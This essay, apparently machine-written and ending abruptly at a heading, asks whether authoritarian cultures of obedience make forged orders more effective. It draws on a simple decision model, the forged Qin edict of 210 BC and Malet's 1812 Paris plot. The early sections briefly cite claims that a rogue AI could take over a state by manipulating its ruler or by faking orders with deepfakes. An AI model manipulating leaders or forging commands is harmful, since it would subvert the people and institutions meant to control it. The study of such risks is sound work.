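# Whether authoritarian cultures of unquestioning obedience make forged orders more effective

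## The two claims and how a subordinate decides whether to check an order

A forged order is a command that falsely appears to come from someone entitled to give it. Conspirators, swindlers and enemy intelligence services have used forged orders to move troops, steal cash and get rid of rivals, under both emperors and elected governments. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper on how small groups might seize power, notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and a broad workforce, which helps explain why power has so far stayed spread out. A forger who can get those people to obey him doesn't need followers of his own.

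Much depends on whether the person who receives the order, often a junior officer or a clerk with little time, carries it out or first checks that it is real. Two claims about that person are reasonable, but they cannot both be right as general rules. One is that people are easier to fool in an army that punishes questions. The other is that they are harder to fool there, because rulers who fear a coup teach their subordinates to trust nobody.

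### Kinds of forged order and ways of checking

Forged orders come in three kinds. The first is a forged document, such as a decree with a copied signature. The second is impersonation, such as a swindler wearing a colonel's coat or a synthetic copy of a general's speech, which *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) mentions as a possible source of false command messages. The third is a misused channel, where someone uses a real seal, office or transmission line without authority. For example, a staff officer might use the headquarters teleprinter to send an order that his commander never approved.

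Different kinds of false orders are detected in different ways. A careful clerk can compare a forged signature with a real one, and a suspicious sentry can ask an impostor for his papers. Neither check works when someone misuses a genuine channel, because the seal is real and the message arrives on the usual line. The recipient can then verify the order only by reaching someone who does not depend on that channel. A single plot can also combine these kinds, as when an impostor posing as a general carries a forged decree.

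Checking is any step a recipient takes to find out whether an order is authentic before carrying it out. In a call-back, the recipient contacts the supposed sender through a channel he chooses himself, such as a phone number from his own directory rather than the one printed on the order. A countersignature is a second person's approval, without which the order is not valid, so a recipient who waits for it is not disobeying anyone. The penalty for checking is what a subordinate expects to suffer for questioning an order that proves genuine, from a superior's irritation to execution. His expectation matters more than what would really happen because he bases his decision on it.

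An autocratic service is an army, police force or security service that answers to a ruler whom courts, parliament and press cannot restrain. A rule-of-law bureaucracy is a state body whose powers and procedures the law sets and courts can review. Real institutions lie between these two types, and one country can contain some closer to each. A democracy's army in wartime, for example, may treat people who question orders far more harshly than its tax office does.

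The definition of a forged order excludes a foolish command that a ruler gives because a courtier, a foreign agent or a computer program has manipulated him. The command is still his, so a subordinate who calls back will hear him confirm it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari is referring to this danger when he argues, in Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that dictatorships are easier for an AI to take over than democracies. The anonymous essay *the easiest pathway to control is through executive power* also treats the head of state as the natural target for a rogue AI, and suggests that China's might be the easiest to use. Manipulating a ruler and forging his orders both exploit the concentration of power in one person, but checking who sent an order protects only against forgery.

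### The two claims

The obedience claim is that unquestioning obedience makes orders easier to forge. The argument is that a subordinate in an autocratic service learns early that asking "is this really from him?" sounds like doubting the ruler, which is dangerous. He also gets used to sudden arrests and overnight reversals, so a forged order for a sudden arrest does not look odd. Very few people hold authority, so one convincing signature can have large effects, and there is no independent court or newspaper to contradict it. The forger only has to make his order look like the ones people already obey without asking, and doesn't have to persuade anyone that it is wise. The eleventh-century Chinese writer Su Shi gave this kind of explanation for the death of the Qin heir in 210 BC.

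The strongest form of the argument is that the discipline that moves an autocrat's genuine orders quickly down the ranks will move forged ones just as quickly, and that he cannot easily keep the first effect without the second.

*Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the obedience claim some indirect support. It lists falsifying orders among the military uses of deepfakes (realistic synthetic video or audio), and cites the political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace for the view that authoritarian regimes are vulnerable to disinformation because they lack institutional feedback. That argument is about rulers who come to believe false things about their own country, so applying it to a lieutenant who believes a false telegram requires a further inference.

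The opposing claim, the suspicion claim, starts from the autocrat's fear of his own armed forces. A ruler who expects a coup spends money and effort to prevent one, using rival guards, political officers and other measures that scholars call coup-proofing. Several of these also protect against forged orders, even if nobody designed them to, because they give someone else the job of watching for unusual troop movements. The same essay that warns about rogue AI also observes that a leader and the people under him have a strong interest in ensuring that legitimate orders go through and that nobody subverts the structure of the state. A subordinate in an autocratic service shares that interest directly, because he may be shot if he opens the armoury to a usurper who then loses.

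On this view, rule-of-law bureaucracies are easier to fool than they seem. Their officials act on correctly completed forms, and the procedures are public, so a forger can study them. Officials also trust one another, and an employee who falls for a good forgery in good faith can expect a reprimand and some training. The strong version of the suspicion claim is that officials who work under the rule of law check the document, while those who work in fear check who is behind it.

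Both claims concern how "effective" forged orders are, which can mean either how likely a given recipient is to obey or how much damage follows if he does. Centralised command plausibly increases the damage, whatever its effect on the likelihood of obedience, because one obedient garrison commander in a capital can matter more than ten provincial officials. A case where a forgery did great harm is therefore weak evidence that recipients in that system were easy to fool.

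### Lawful orders and authentic orders

A soldier's duty to refuse unlawful orders mostly doesn't protect against forged ones, though discussions of obedience in democracies often treat it as if it did. An order's lawfulness depends on what it commands and on the powers of the person who gives it, while its authenticity depends on whether its supposed sender actually gave it. A forged order to move a battalion to another barracks can be lawful in content, and a real commander can give a criminal order.

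American military law shows how different the two questions are. Ghiotto's *(Un)lawful Orders* describes the test that courts-martial apply when an accused pleads that he was following orders. The judge first decides whether the order was lawful. If it was not, the subordinate is still not criminally liable unless he knew it was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known. The test took its modern form in the case of Lieutenant William Calley, whose platoon killed unarmed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968. Calley testified that his captain had ordered the killing. The court that upheld his murder conviction held that an order to kill infants and unarmed civilians was so plainly illegal that even the most ignorant soldier had to know it. Its reasoning did not depend on the captain's identity. The soldiers who refused to take part did so because of what Calley wanted them to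 do, and they did not need to check with headquarters first.

Unless an order to perform a military duty is obviously criminal, American military courts infer that it is lawful and, in the standard phrase, that it "is disobeyed at the peril of the subordinate". Ghiotto gives the example of a serviceman who refused an anthrax vaccination. A court-martial reduced him to the lowest grade, confined him for thirty days and gave him a bad-conduct discharge. On appeal in 2006, Chief Judge Gierke confirmed the presumption but added that a service member may challenge the lawfulness of an order when he receives it. American law therefore lets a subordinate question whether a superior may lawfully give an order, which is different from questioning whether the superior is who he claims to be.

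An order's authenticity does matter indirectly in law. To convict a soldier of wilfully disobeying a superior officer, a US court-martial has to find that the officer was his superior and that he knew it. A soldier who ignores a forged order has not committed this offence. But he learns of the forgery only afterwards, so when he decides whether to obey, he faces the same presumption of lawfulness as he would with a genuine order.

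Lawyers differ on how binding the duty to refuse is. An article on the law and policy site Just Security treats refusing illegal orders as a duty of every member of the armed forces. It also describes a bargain in which the military obeys orders and the chain of command commits itself to processes that keep those orders lawful. A piece in the legal publication Lawfare finds a strong professional norm of disobeying illegal orders, but no duty backed by a criminal sanction. The disagreement matters little for forged orders, since even the strictest duty to refuse would apply to an order's content rather than to who sent it. Maurer, in *The Generals’ Constitution in Extremis*, examines one of the hardest problems in this literature, in which a president gives a senior commander an apparently lawful order to use force at home in ways that may violate civil rights. Everyone in that scenario knows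 who gave the order, so calling back to check would only produce the same order.

Legal review can still catch a forgery by accident. Ghiotto describes the chain of command as a series of checkpoints at which each commander has to consider whether an order is lawful. A commander with doubts will ask his legal adviser or his own superior, and the query may eventually reach the supposed sender, who has never heard of the matter. This is an advantage of a system in which people may raise legal doubts, but it works only for orders that look legally doubtful. A competent forger will avoid those by asking for something routine and supplying the paperwork.

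Subordinates also need to know which channels count as official, which is closer to a question of authenticity than of lawfulness. *Tweets as Lawful Orders*, a commentary on the blog Outside the Beltway, argues that the military must treat any public direction from an American president, in whatever forum, as an order and execute it unless it is manifestly illegal, or at least "clarify it". The commentary reports a frequent objection that orders do not work that way. The objectors have the stronger case on security. If any public message can be an order, anyone who breaks into the president's account can send orders to the military. An army that accepts orders only through fixed channels spares its officers that problem, though it still has to guard those channels.

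### When checking pays

The following model uses invented numbers and is only meant to illustrate where the obedience claim and the suspicion claim disagree. Suppose the recipient of an order can either obey at once or check first. Let q be his estimate of the chance that the order is forged, and d the chance that a check would expose a forgery. Let F be the loss he personally suffers if he obeys a forgery, and C the penalty for checking an order that turns out to be genuine.

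If the order is forged, a check saves him F with probability d. If the order is genuine, the check costs him C. He gains by checking when

q × d × F > (1 − q) × C.

Take q = 0.01, so that one order in a hundred is forged, and d = 0.9.

| Loss from obeying a forgery (F) | Penalty for checking (C) | Expected gain from checking | Expected cost of checking | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.98 | obeys |
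| 100 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.495 | checks |
| 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 9.9 | obeys |
| 1,000 | 5 | 9 | 4.95 | checks |

With F at 100, a penalty of 2 is enough to stop the subordinate from checking. With F at 1,000, he checks despite a penalty of 5, ten times the 0.5 he accepted before. Dividing both sides by C shows that, with these values of q and d, he checks whenever F is more than 110 times C, so his decision depends only on the ratio of F to C.

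A harsh regime raises both C, the punishment for questioning the ruler's order, and F, the punishment for handing the arsenal to an impostor. If it makes both ten times worse, the recipient behaves exactly as he did before, because whether he checks depends on the ratio between them. This logic favours neither the obedience claim, which amounts to saying that autocracies raise C faster than F, nor the suspicion claim, which amounts to saying that they raise F faster than C or improve d.

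Leniency has no fixed effect for the same reason. In an easygoing office, an employee who falls for a forgery might lose only 10, because everyone accepts that he acted in good faith, and he might lose 0.1 in embarrassment by asking an awkward question. Checking then has an expected gain of 0.09 and an expected loss of 0.099, so he obeys. The American defence of obedience to orders also reduces the incentive to check. A soldier tricked by a forger into doing something that looked lawful could presumably rely on it, which is fair to him but lowers his F.

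In a coup, the loss from obeying a forged order usually depends on whether the forger wins. If the punishment for helping a failed usurper is 1,000, but the recipient thinks the usurper has a 90% chance of succeeding and will punish no one who helped him, then F falls to 100. If the penalty for checking is 2, that drop makes a recipient who would have checked obey instead. A severe punishment for treason gives less protection than it appears to, because it applies only if the regime survives, while the ruler can punish an impertinent question right away.

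The forger can also influence these quantities. He can keep the content ordinary, so that q seems small. He can demand secrecy, which discourages call-backs and lowers d. He can also set a short deadline, which makes any delay look like sabotage and raises C. All three tricks work in any kind of state.

Warning everyone about forgeries raises q, but it can also stop an army from responding to its own commanders. Byman and colleagues point out that soldiers who have learned to treat their leaders' instructions as possible fakes may ignore genuine ones, which they call the "mirror image" of obeying false ones. The model above doesn't include ignoring an order as an option, but in practice a frightened recipient who cannot check an order can ignore it.

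### Rules, captured centres and independent routes

An institution can bring C close to zero by making checks compulsory. If the regulations require every duty officer to call back before he releases weapons, a call-back does not suggest disloyalty. If C drops to 0.01, with F at 100 and d at 0.9, checking is worthwhile as soon as more than about one order in 9,000 is forged. The recipient no longer needs courage, or even a suspicion, to check. Autocracies can write such rules as easily as democracies can, and probably have more motive to do so.

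A written rule is not enough, though. If generals shout at the duty officer who follows it, he will learn the real value of C. Compulsory checks also take time, and in an emergency the delay may do more harm than a forged order would.

Rules of this kind help little against a captured centre, where the forger controls the office or line that would answer a call-back. Then d falls towards zero, because the recipient rings the palace and a conspirator confirms the forged order. He may be worse off than if he had not called, since he is now more confident in the order and the conspirators know that he has doubts. When d is zero, the check is worthless at any value of F, however much he fears obeying a forgery.

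The concentration of power that the obedience claim criticizes causes most of the harm here. Hsing I-tien (2025), in *趙高與秦朝的終結* (on the eunuch Zhao Gao and the end of the Qin dynasty), sees a structural fault in Chinese imperial rule. In theory one man held all power, and when he was mediocre, anyone close to him who had his trust could borrow his authority. Hsing is writing about centuries of palace politics, not forgery as such, but the person best placed to borrow a ruler's authority is usually also the person who answers questions on his behalf.

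The defence is to have more than one way of reaching the true authority. If each route has a 0.6 chance of getting through, a recipient with one route has a d of 0.6. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, and with three it is 1 − 0.4³, or 0.936. In the earlier example, with q at 0.01 and F at 100, a recipient facing a penalty of 0.8 would obey if he had one route and check if he had three.

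That arithmetic assumes that the routes are independent. Three telephones that run through one switchboard count as a single route, because whoever seizes the switchboard controls all three. It also assumes that the recipient isn't reprimanded for each extra call. The second route adds 0.24 to d and the third only 0.096, so if every call brings a new reprimand, he will soon stop calling. Finally, if he gets confirmation by two routes and a denial by the third, the forgery is exposed only if he treats the disagreement as a reason to stop.

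In a rule-of-law state, the extra routes for checking an order may be a court, another ministry, a member of parliament or a newspaper. An autocratic service may have a party secretary or a secret-police liaison officer who reports separately to the ruler. The democratic list is not always longer, and a lieutenant may not be able to use it at three in the morning. Whether a forged order works depends on how many independent people he can reach before he has to act.

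### The missing comparison

The direct way to settle the dispute would be to count forged orders under different kinds of government and see how often recipients obeyed. The most obvious existing datasets, which cover coups, do not allow this. The Cline Center at the University of Illinois keeps a list of coups and coup plots since 1945, which had 1,161 events and 29 variables in February 2026. Its description covers how far each attempt got, who started it and what became of the leader. *The Varieties of Coups D’état* (Chin, Carter and Wright, 2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which covers the identity and aims of coup-makers and their relation to the regime. Neither dataset's summary mentions forged orders. Coups are also a poor unit for this count, since many involve no forgery and some forged orders, such as those given by a swindler in uniform, are not part of a coup.

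*Merging AI Incidents Research with Political Misinformation Research* (Walker, Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a database of deepfakes that began with videos and images, mainly from the United States. The database at first left out audio-only fakes, so a cloned voice on a telephone would not have qualified. Its main variables include the target's response and any reported harm, but not the type of regime or whether a recipient checked before acting. None of these three projects supplies the comparison, though some narrower collection may exist in military history or police records.

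Any collection of forged orders would suffer from selection bias. A forgery that a sergeant spots and throws away leaves little trace, and one that succeeds completely may never be discovered. Among the remaining cases, a free press and open trials bring embarrassing ones to public notice, while an autocratic service can keep its own secret until the regime falls and the archives open. The known cases can therefore show how a forged order worked and why somebody did or did not check it, but not how often forgeries succeed in either kind of state.

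## The forged edict that killed the Qin heir, 210 BC

Su Shi was explaining a story from the *Records of the Grand Historian*, which the court historian Sima Qian wrote more than a century after the events. The First Emperor of Qin, who had conquered the rival Chinese states by 221 BC, had more than twenty sons but never named a crown prince. His eldest, Fusu, annoyed him by criticising his harsh treatment of scholars, so the emperor sent him to the northern frontier to supervise General Meng Tian's army of 300,000 men.

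In 210 BC the emperor fell ill while touring the east. He dictated a letter telling Fusu to meet the funeral cortège at the capital and bury him there, which most readers have taken as a choice of heir. He died at Shaqiu before any messenger had left with it. Zhao Gao held both the letter and the imperial seal. He ran the emperor's carriages and had taught law to a younger prince, Huhai. Zhao also had a grudge against the general's family. According to Sima Qian's biography of Meng Tian, the general's brother Meng Yi had once sentenced Zhao to death, and only the emperor's pardon had saved him. Meng Yi might have interfered at Shaqiu, but the emperor had sent him to pray to the mountains and rivers.

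Zhao won over Huhai and then the chancellor, Li Si, whom he warned that Fusu would replace him with Meng Tian. Zhao needed Li Si as much as he needed the seal. According to lecture notes on the coup from Radio Television Hong Kong, he could hardly have commanded the officials without the chancellor's office behind him. The three destroyed the letter and forged a new edict that called Fusu an unfilial son and ordered him to kill himself with the sword sent with it. The edict also condemned Meng Tian to death, on the grounds that he must have known what the prince was planning and had failed to correct him. The conspirators kept the corpse travelling in its carriage as if the emperor were alive, and loaded salted fish onto the carts to cover the smell. Hsing notes that only five or six eunuchs besides the conspirators knew he was dead.

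The edict was forged, but it carried the real seal and an imperial envoy delivered it. Nobody at the frontier could have detected the forgery by examining the document.

### Fusu obeys and Meng Tian asks

Fusu read the edict, wept and went to an inner room to kill himself. Meng Tian tried to stop him, arguing that the emperor was away from the capital, had named no heir and had trusted the two of them with a huge army. Now that a single envoy had come, he asked, "how do you know it is not a fraud?" He urged Fusu to ask for confirmation first, since they could still die if the order was confirmed. The envoy kept pressing Fusu to hurry. Fusu replied, "When a father orders his son to die, how can he ask again?" and killed himself.

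Meng Tian refused to kill himself as Fusu had. Sima Qian writes that he doubted the edict and asked again. The envoy handed him over to the law officers and replaced him, and Huhai made one of Li Si's retainers overseer of the army. When Huhai heard that Fusu was dead, he wanted to release Meng Tian, but Zhao Gao feared that the Meng family would return to power and worked against his release.

Huhai took the throne as Second Emperor and later sent another envoy to the prison. Meng Tian told him that even in chains he had enough support to rebel, but that he would not do so out of duty to his ancestors and the late emperor. He then told the story of the Duke of Zhou, a regent accused of plotting, whom the young king cleared after finding a document in the archives that proved his loyalty. Meng Tian also cited an old maxim about checking a matter against several sources. The envoy answered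 that his orders were to carry out the sentence and that he did not dare report the general's words. Meng Tian took poison. This order did come from the man on the throne, so confirming it would not have helped him.

### Su Shi's explanation

Su Shi (1037–1101), a poet and official who had been imprisoned and exiled for his writings, discusses the emperor's precautions in his essay "Zhao Gao and Li Si", in the collection *Dongpo zhilin*. He thinks they were good. A loyal general held the frontier, a prince watched the general, and the general's brother, Meng Yi, sat at court. They failed because Meng Yi happened to be away on an errand. Su concludes that a wise ruler removes the causes of disorder instead of relying on clever safeguards, and the first cause he names is the employment of a eunuch like Zhao Gao. This is an argument against the suspicion claim, since the safeguards he describes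 are a form of coup-proofing.

He then imagines an objector asking why Li Si, who was no fool, took such a risk. Fusu was popular enough for rebels to use his name after his death, and Meng Tian commanded the army. If the two men had asked for confirmation, the plotters would have been finished.

Su's answer contains both reasons for the claim that obedience makes forged orders more effective. The first is fear, which he traces to Shang Yang, the minister who remade Qin's laws in the fourth century BC. Those laws treated death as a light penalty, and killing a convict's relatives was routine. Officials were so terrified that they felt lucky if they merely died, and they would not ask a ruler to repeat himself. Li Si relied on this. The second reason is that Fusu and Meng Tian knew the emperor as a fierce man who never changed his mind, so it did not occur to them that the edict was false.

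Su supports the argument with two stories about severe laws rebounding on the people who relied on them. When Shang Yang fled, he could find nowhere to stay because his own rules had made people afraid to shelter a stranger. And when the assassin Jing Ke chased the future First Emperor round a pillar in his throne room, the armed guards looked on without helping. *The Qin Dynasty* (Eno, 2010) retells a version in which the courtiers have no weapons because Qin law forbade anyone to carry them at court. Sima Qian's account also includes armed guards, but they stood below the hall and could not come up without a summons, so a rule that protected the king from his own men nearly got him killed.

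Su instead recommends forbearance and plain, easy government. The ruler's wishes are then easy to understand and his subjects can easily reach him, so a traitor has no opportunity. Su concedes that such a ruler's commands will not be obeyed as completely as Shang Yang's were, but he says the sages would still refuse to give up this way of governing for fuller obedience.

Near the end, Su compares Fusu with the heir of Emperor Wu of Han, who rebelled in 91 BC after enemies accused him of witchcraft. Both men had fathers who killed readily, and neither saw any point in appealing. Su writes that sons of such men can only die or rebel, and that Li Si was shrewd enough to know Fusu would not rebel.

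### Fear, filial duty and a captured centre

Sima Qian reports that Meng Tian dared to ask, which is a difficulty for Su, who writes as though neither man did. Meng Tian lived under the same laws as the heir, served the same emperor and read the same edict, so something other than the law has to explain why the two behaved differently. Severe laws might still make most people obey, and two men are too few to settle that.

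It is also unclear what Fusu had left to fear. Obeying meant death, and Meng Tian's point was that asking first could hardly make things worse. Su's best reply would be that the threat to relatives mattered, since a man might kill himself promptly in the hope of sparing his family. But Sima Qian does not have Fusu mention this threat.

Fusu does mention his father. The forgers had accused him of being unfilial, and asking for proof could have looked like a confession. Filial duty also mattered in Qin politics. The Hong Kong lecture notes describe it as part of an ethics that the Chinese states had long shared, and cite excavated manuals that taught Qin officials morals along with law. The notes suggest that Fusu may have killed himself out of a habit of absolute obedience to edicts, extreme fear of his father, or despair about his political position. The sources don't show which explanation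 is right, and all three could be true.

Su's comparison with the Han prince concerns despair, which works differently from fear of punishment. A man who despairs thinks asking is useless because the ruler will not relent. That gives him a good reason not to beg for mercy, but little reason not to check whether a document is genuine. The Chinese phrase for "ask again" covers both, and the two men may have meant different things by it. Meng Tian wanted to know whether the emperor had sent the order, but Fusu answered as if Meng Tian had proposed pleading with the emperor. If so, this is a more interesting version of the obedience claim than the one about terror: where nobody may appeal against an order, people can forget that checking it is different from appealing.

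The soldiers obeyed as well. An envoy arrested the commander of 300,000 men in his own province, and Sima Qian mentions no resistance. Su would attribute this to fear, but Eno gives other reasons for the docility of Qin's army. The nobility was weak, the king had long controlled all military operations, and soldiers earned social rank by fighting well. Qin's generals do not seem to have used their prestige to gain influence at court. Men in such an army may follow a sealed order because the system has treated them well.

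Seeking confirmation would not have exposed the forgery, because the only person who could disown the edict was dead. Any query sent to the emperor would have gone to Zhao Gao, who had the seal, or to Li Si, who ran the administration. This is an almost pure case of a captured centre, and it would have defeated a messenger from a mild government just as well. Qin did have procedures for official documents. Records excavated at Liye show that its county offices drafted, reviewed and sealed their papers in separate steps, and recorded when each one left and how it travelled. According to the lecture notes, we should not assume that imperial edicts followed the same routine. Even if they usually did, at Shaqiu one man both attended the emperor and kept his seal, and the chancellor who should have objected had joined the plot.

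Asking for confirmation could still have delayed the plotters, who had little time. They had a decaying body to hide and no settled succession, and Fusu, alive at the head of an army, would have been a serious rival once news of the emperor's death got out. The lecture notes suggest that even a slight hesitation could have let the northern army overturn the coup, which seems too confident. Meng Tian hesitated and lost his command at once, although by then he no longer had a prince to rally the troops around. Su's objector was probably right that the plot depended on Fusu dying quickly, but his belief that a request for confirmation would have destroyed the plotters is much less certain.

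### The rival account

There may have been no forgery. In 2009 Peking University received a large collection of bamboo strips that included a short text called the *Zhao Zheng shu*, after the First Emperor's personal name. Kudō (2017), a Japanese study of how the text portrays Qin, transcribes it in full. In this account, the dying ruler asks his ministers to discuss who should succeed him. Li Si and a colleague propose Huhai, because the capital is far off and they fear that great ministers may plot. The ruler replies, "Approved." Huhai takes the throne and has Fusu and Meng Tian killed. Zhao Gao is a convict servant whom Huhai frees and promotes only afterwards, so he has no seal to misuse. The text also has no conversation at the frontier about asking for confirmation of the order.

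On that account, Fusu died by order of a lawful successor, and asking for confirmation would have shown that the order was genuine. The case would then be evidence about obedience to cruel orders, not forged ones.

The strips came from looted tombs, so most of their archaeological context is lost. Tong (2021), in *Framing the Qin collapse*, reports suspicions of modern forgery in the collection but finds that close physical study supports the strips' authenticity. He thinks the text is probably older than Sima Qian's history, though that doesn't make it true. Kudō reads it as a moral tale about a ruler who ignored advice, and the approved succession suits the tale because it contrasts a father who listened to his ministers with a son who would not. He cautions that the text is safe evidence only of how people under the Han dynasty pictured Qin.

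Hsing defends Sima Qian more firmly. He classes the *Zhao Zheng shu* with the persuaders' anecdotes of the period, whose tellers cared more about a striking speech than a reliable source. He thinks Sima Qian almost certainly knew this version and rejected it. He also argues that the secret events at Shaqiu could have become known, since the eunuchs involved could have talked and rebels in 209 BC had already heard that Fusu should have inherited. In an edict from his first year, which archaeologists recovered from a well in Hunan, the Second Emperor claims to be acting on his father's last instructions, but a usurper would have claimed the same.

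Still, Sima Qian also had a lesson to teach. Tong compares a speech that appears in both works and argues that Sima Qian, or his father, who began the history, reworked such material to show a dynasty falling because its rulers would not hear criticism and its ministers would not offer it. A prince who dies rather than question an order fits that lesson well, so the explanation Su Shi found in the story may be one its author put there. The exchange between Fusu and Meng Tian is also harder to trace than the plot, since the eunuchs who, in Hsing's account, talked about the plot were at Shaqiu, far from the frontier. If Sima Qian or an earlier storyteller made up the dialogue, the forgery could still have happened, but nobody would know why Fusu obeyed it.

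## General Malet's forged decree, Paris 1812

Claude-François de Malet, a French general in custody, invented a ruler's death rather than hiding a real one as the Qin conspirators had. On 23 October 1812 he told the Paris garrison that Napoleon, then in Russia with most of his army, had died outside Moscow. The lie gave him control of a good part of the troops in the capital for a few hours.

Malet was a republican whom the police had detained since 1808 for an earlier plot, and by 1812 they were holding him in a private nursing home. Hamel's *Histoire des deux conspirations du général Malet* draws on the national archives and prints the forged papers from Malet's own drafts. Hamel was also a republican and thought Malet a hero, so the documents he prints are more reliable than his judgments of motive.

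### The papers

The main forgery was a Senate decree, supposedly passed at a session that opened at eight in the evening on 22 October. It announced that Napoleon had died on 7 October, abolished the imperial government and named a provisional one of fifteen members. It gave Malet command of Paris in place of General Hulin, with four million francs to reward people who helped him. Officials who obstructed the change would be outlawed and lose their property. Men Napoleon had recently called up into the National Guard could go home.

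The decree bore three senators' names, but Malet had certified the copy himself, so the proof of his appointment rested on his own word. An order of the day offered officers double pay and soldiers a daily bonus, and separate letters promoted the commanders he needed. The publisher's description of Lentz's *La conspiration du général Malet* (2012) calls the documents crude, whereas Hamel thought anyone could have believed them. Their quality mattered little, since nothing suggests that any of the officers who obeyed compared them with a genuine decree.

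### From the barracks to the police ministry

Malet left the nursing home at about ten in the evening through a garden door to which he had a key. In a borrowed room he put on a general's uniform. He dressed a corporal named Rateau as his aide-de-camp, and a young law graduate named Boutreux put on a tricolour sash to pose as a police commissioner. Both men later said they had believed the Senate's orders were genuine. According to Hamel, rain kept the three indoors until half past three, though LeMay, in *The Conspiracy of General Malet, 1812*, says they set out an hour earlier. Rateau belonged to the Paris Guard, the city's garrison regiments, and Hamel is sure that he supplied that night's password.

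Soon after four they woke Colonel Soulier, who commanded the roughly one thousand men of the National Guard's 10th cohort. *Henri Clarke, Minister of War, and the Malet Conspiracy* (Dague, 1996) describes them as men with flat feet and similar defects, mobilised to free fitter troops for Russia. Malet introduced himself as General Lamotte, a real officer. Boutreux read out a letter, signed by Malet as the new commander of Paris, that promoted Soulier to general and ordered him to put his cohort under Lamotte's command. Soulier was to assemble the men in silence and not send for officers who slept outside the barracks, which kept away some of the people most likely to ask questions.

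Soulier was ill and so upset that he changed his linen three or four times without noticing. He asked for no further proof. He sent for his adjutant-major, Captain Piquerel, told him that the emperor was dead and ordered him to turn out the cohort for the visitor. Boutreux read the decree to the men by lantern light, and nobody objected.

After that, Malet hardly needed his forgeries within the cohort, because deceiving Soulier alone had given him the use of a thousand men. Piquerel had received a genuine order from his colonel, and if he had gone back upstairs to check, Soulier would have confirmed it. The same was true of every lieutenant and sergeant below him.

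At about six Malet marched to La Force prison, where the gaoler saw a general, a commissioner and a column of troops and released Generals Lahorie and Guidal, whom the government had held without trial. Malet handed them their papers, which they didn't stop to read, and sent them to arrest the minister of police, Savary. At their trial Lahorie insisted he had thought the change of government was real, and Hamel believes Guidal thought so too.

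In *Mémoires du duc de Rovigo, pour servir à l'histoire de l'empereur Napoléon*, Savary recalls waking at seven to the sound of soldiers breaking down his doors. His own guards had not asked what the noise was about. Lahorie told him that the emperor had died on 8 October. Savary answered that he had a letter Napoleon had written on that date and offered to show it. Lahorie, his jaw trembling, kept repeating that it was impossible, but in Savary's account he never looked at the letter.

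Savary then turned to the soldiers, who told him that a general none of them knew had brought them. He explained that Lahorie was a prisoner who should have been in La Force, and ordered the cohort's captain adjutant-major, a post Piquerel held, to arrest Lahorie. He warned the captain that he might face a firing squad within a quarter of an hour. The captain wavered, then said he would take Savary wherever he was told to. Savary published this account in 1828 and may have improved his own part, since he had a humiliating arrest to explain away. If the exchange happened roughly as he tells it, the captain heard a minister deny the stranger's story and still followed the stranger.

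By about eight Lahorie had also arrested the prefect of police, Pasquier. Lahorie told the guards at police headquarters to let through only people carrying a card stamped with the letter L, the same stamp Malet had put on Soulier's orders. The guards enforced this with bayonets against the police's own agents. Soldiers who had not checked Malet's credentials were strictly enforcing an authentication system he had set up.

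### Two men who did not ask

Colonel Rabbe, who commanded the first regiment of the Paris Guard, got his papers from an adjutant at about half past seven. Hamel doubts that any officer was more attached to the Empire. Rabbe cried out that they were lost, then sent his companies to the posts Malet had listed. He did not contact garrison headquarters. Later that morning Laborde, a staff officer there, asked him how he could have moved troops without an order from headquarters, and Rabbe could hardly remember what orders he had given.

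Count Frochot, the prefect of the Seine and chief civil official in Paris, was riding in from his country house when a messenger brought him a note from a colleague saying, in two words of Latin, that the emperor was dead. At the city hall Soulier handed him the decree. Frochot read it carefully, including the list that named him to the provisional government. He did not question the decree or the Senate's power to abolish the Empire, and he had a room prepared for the new government, which was due to meet at nine.

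### The staff officers on the place Vendôme

Malet had gone with one company to the place Vendôme, where the garrison commander, Hulin, lived across from his headquarters. He told Hulin that the emperor was dead and that he had come to replace and arrest him. Hulin asked, "Where are your orders?" Malet said, "Here they are," and shot him in the face. Hulin survived with the ball in his jaw. According to Dague, Malet had also come for the division's official seal, and got it. With the seal, he could have gone beyond forging documents and misused a real official channel.

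Malet's letter to Colonel Doucet, the chief of staff, had already arrived. It made Doucet a general and told him to confine Laborde to quarters. According to Dague, Doucet knew that Napoleon had written to Hulin and to the war minister, Clarke, since 7 October, and that the Senate had not met on the night of the 22nd. Either fact was enough to expose the decree. Dague says Doucet recognised Malet as an old conspirator, whereas in Hamel's version Laborde tells Malet that he is supposed to be under surveillance.

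Malet had entered the building without his troops. When he drew a pistol, Doucet seized his arms from behind and Laborde threw himself on him. They showed him, bound and gagged, to the soldiers from the balcony, and Doucet shouted that the emperor was alive. The troops went back to barracks as readily as they had come. According to Dague, the attempt was over by nine.

Some who had believed the forgery were slow to give it up. Soulier kept showing Laborde his orders and the decree, and gave way only when Frochot joined in. When Prefect Pasquier returned from prison to police headquarters, Lieutenant Beaumont of the Paris Guard tried to arrest him again, and Pasquier hid in a pharmacy. Beaumont treated the true report as a trick, the danger that Byman and colleagues described in relation to deepfakes.

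### Who paid

A military commission tried the case on 27 October and gave its verdict early the next morning or the one after. Hamel names twenty-four defendants, fourteen condemned to death and ten acquitted. A firing squad shot twelve of the condemned on 29 October: Malet, Lahorie, Guidal, a Corsican prisoner who had merely walked out of La Force with the two generals, and eight officers of the cohort and the Paris Guard, including Soulier and Piquerel. Rabbe and Rateau were imprisoned instead. Nine of the ten acquitted men lost their posts and stayed in prison anyway. The police caught Boutreux in November, and he was executed later. Dague says twenty-three were tried, all were convicted and all but two were shot on 31 October, but Hamel is the better guide because he lists each man's name and sentence.

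Frochot lost both his offices in December. Doucet and Laborde received promotions, this time real ones.

Piquerel argued in his defence that he had obeyed orders. He taught the regulations to the sergeants, and he recited them to the court: each rank obeys the one above, nobody may interpret an order, and disobedience carries the death penalty. He assembled the cohort because his colonel told him to, and he shouted "Long live the Emperor" when a staff officer told him to.

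In the first section's model, the army's rules already made the penalty for checking an order very high, if a court treated a query as disobedience. The executions made the loss from obeying a forgery equally high. An officer who read the verdict learned that he could die for checking an order or for obeying a forged one, but he did not learn whom he was allowed to ask. Hamel reports only one precaution, which concerned uniforms. Clarke wanted to seize every senior officer's coat in the second-hand shops, found that he would have to pay for them, and settled for making the dealers tell the police who bought military clothing.

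### Why they obeyed

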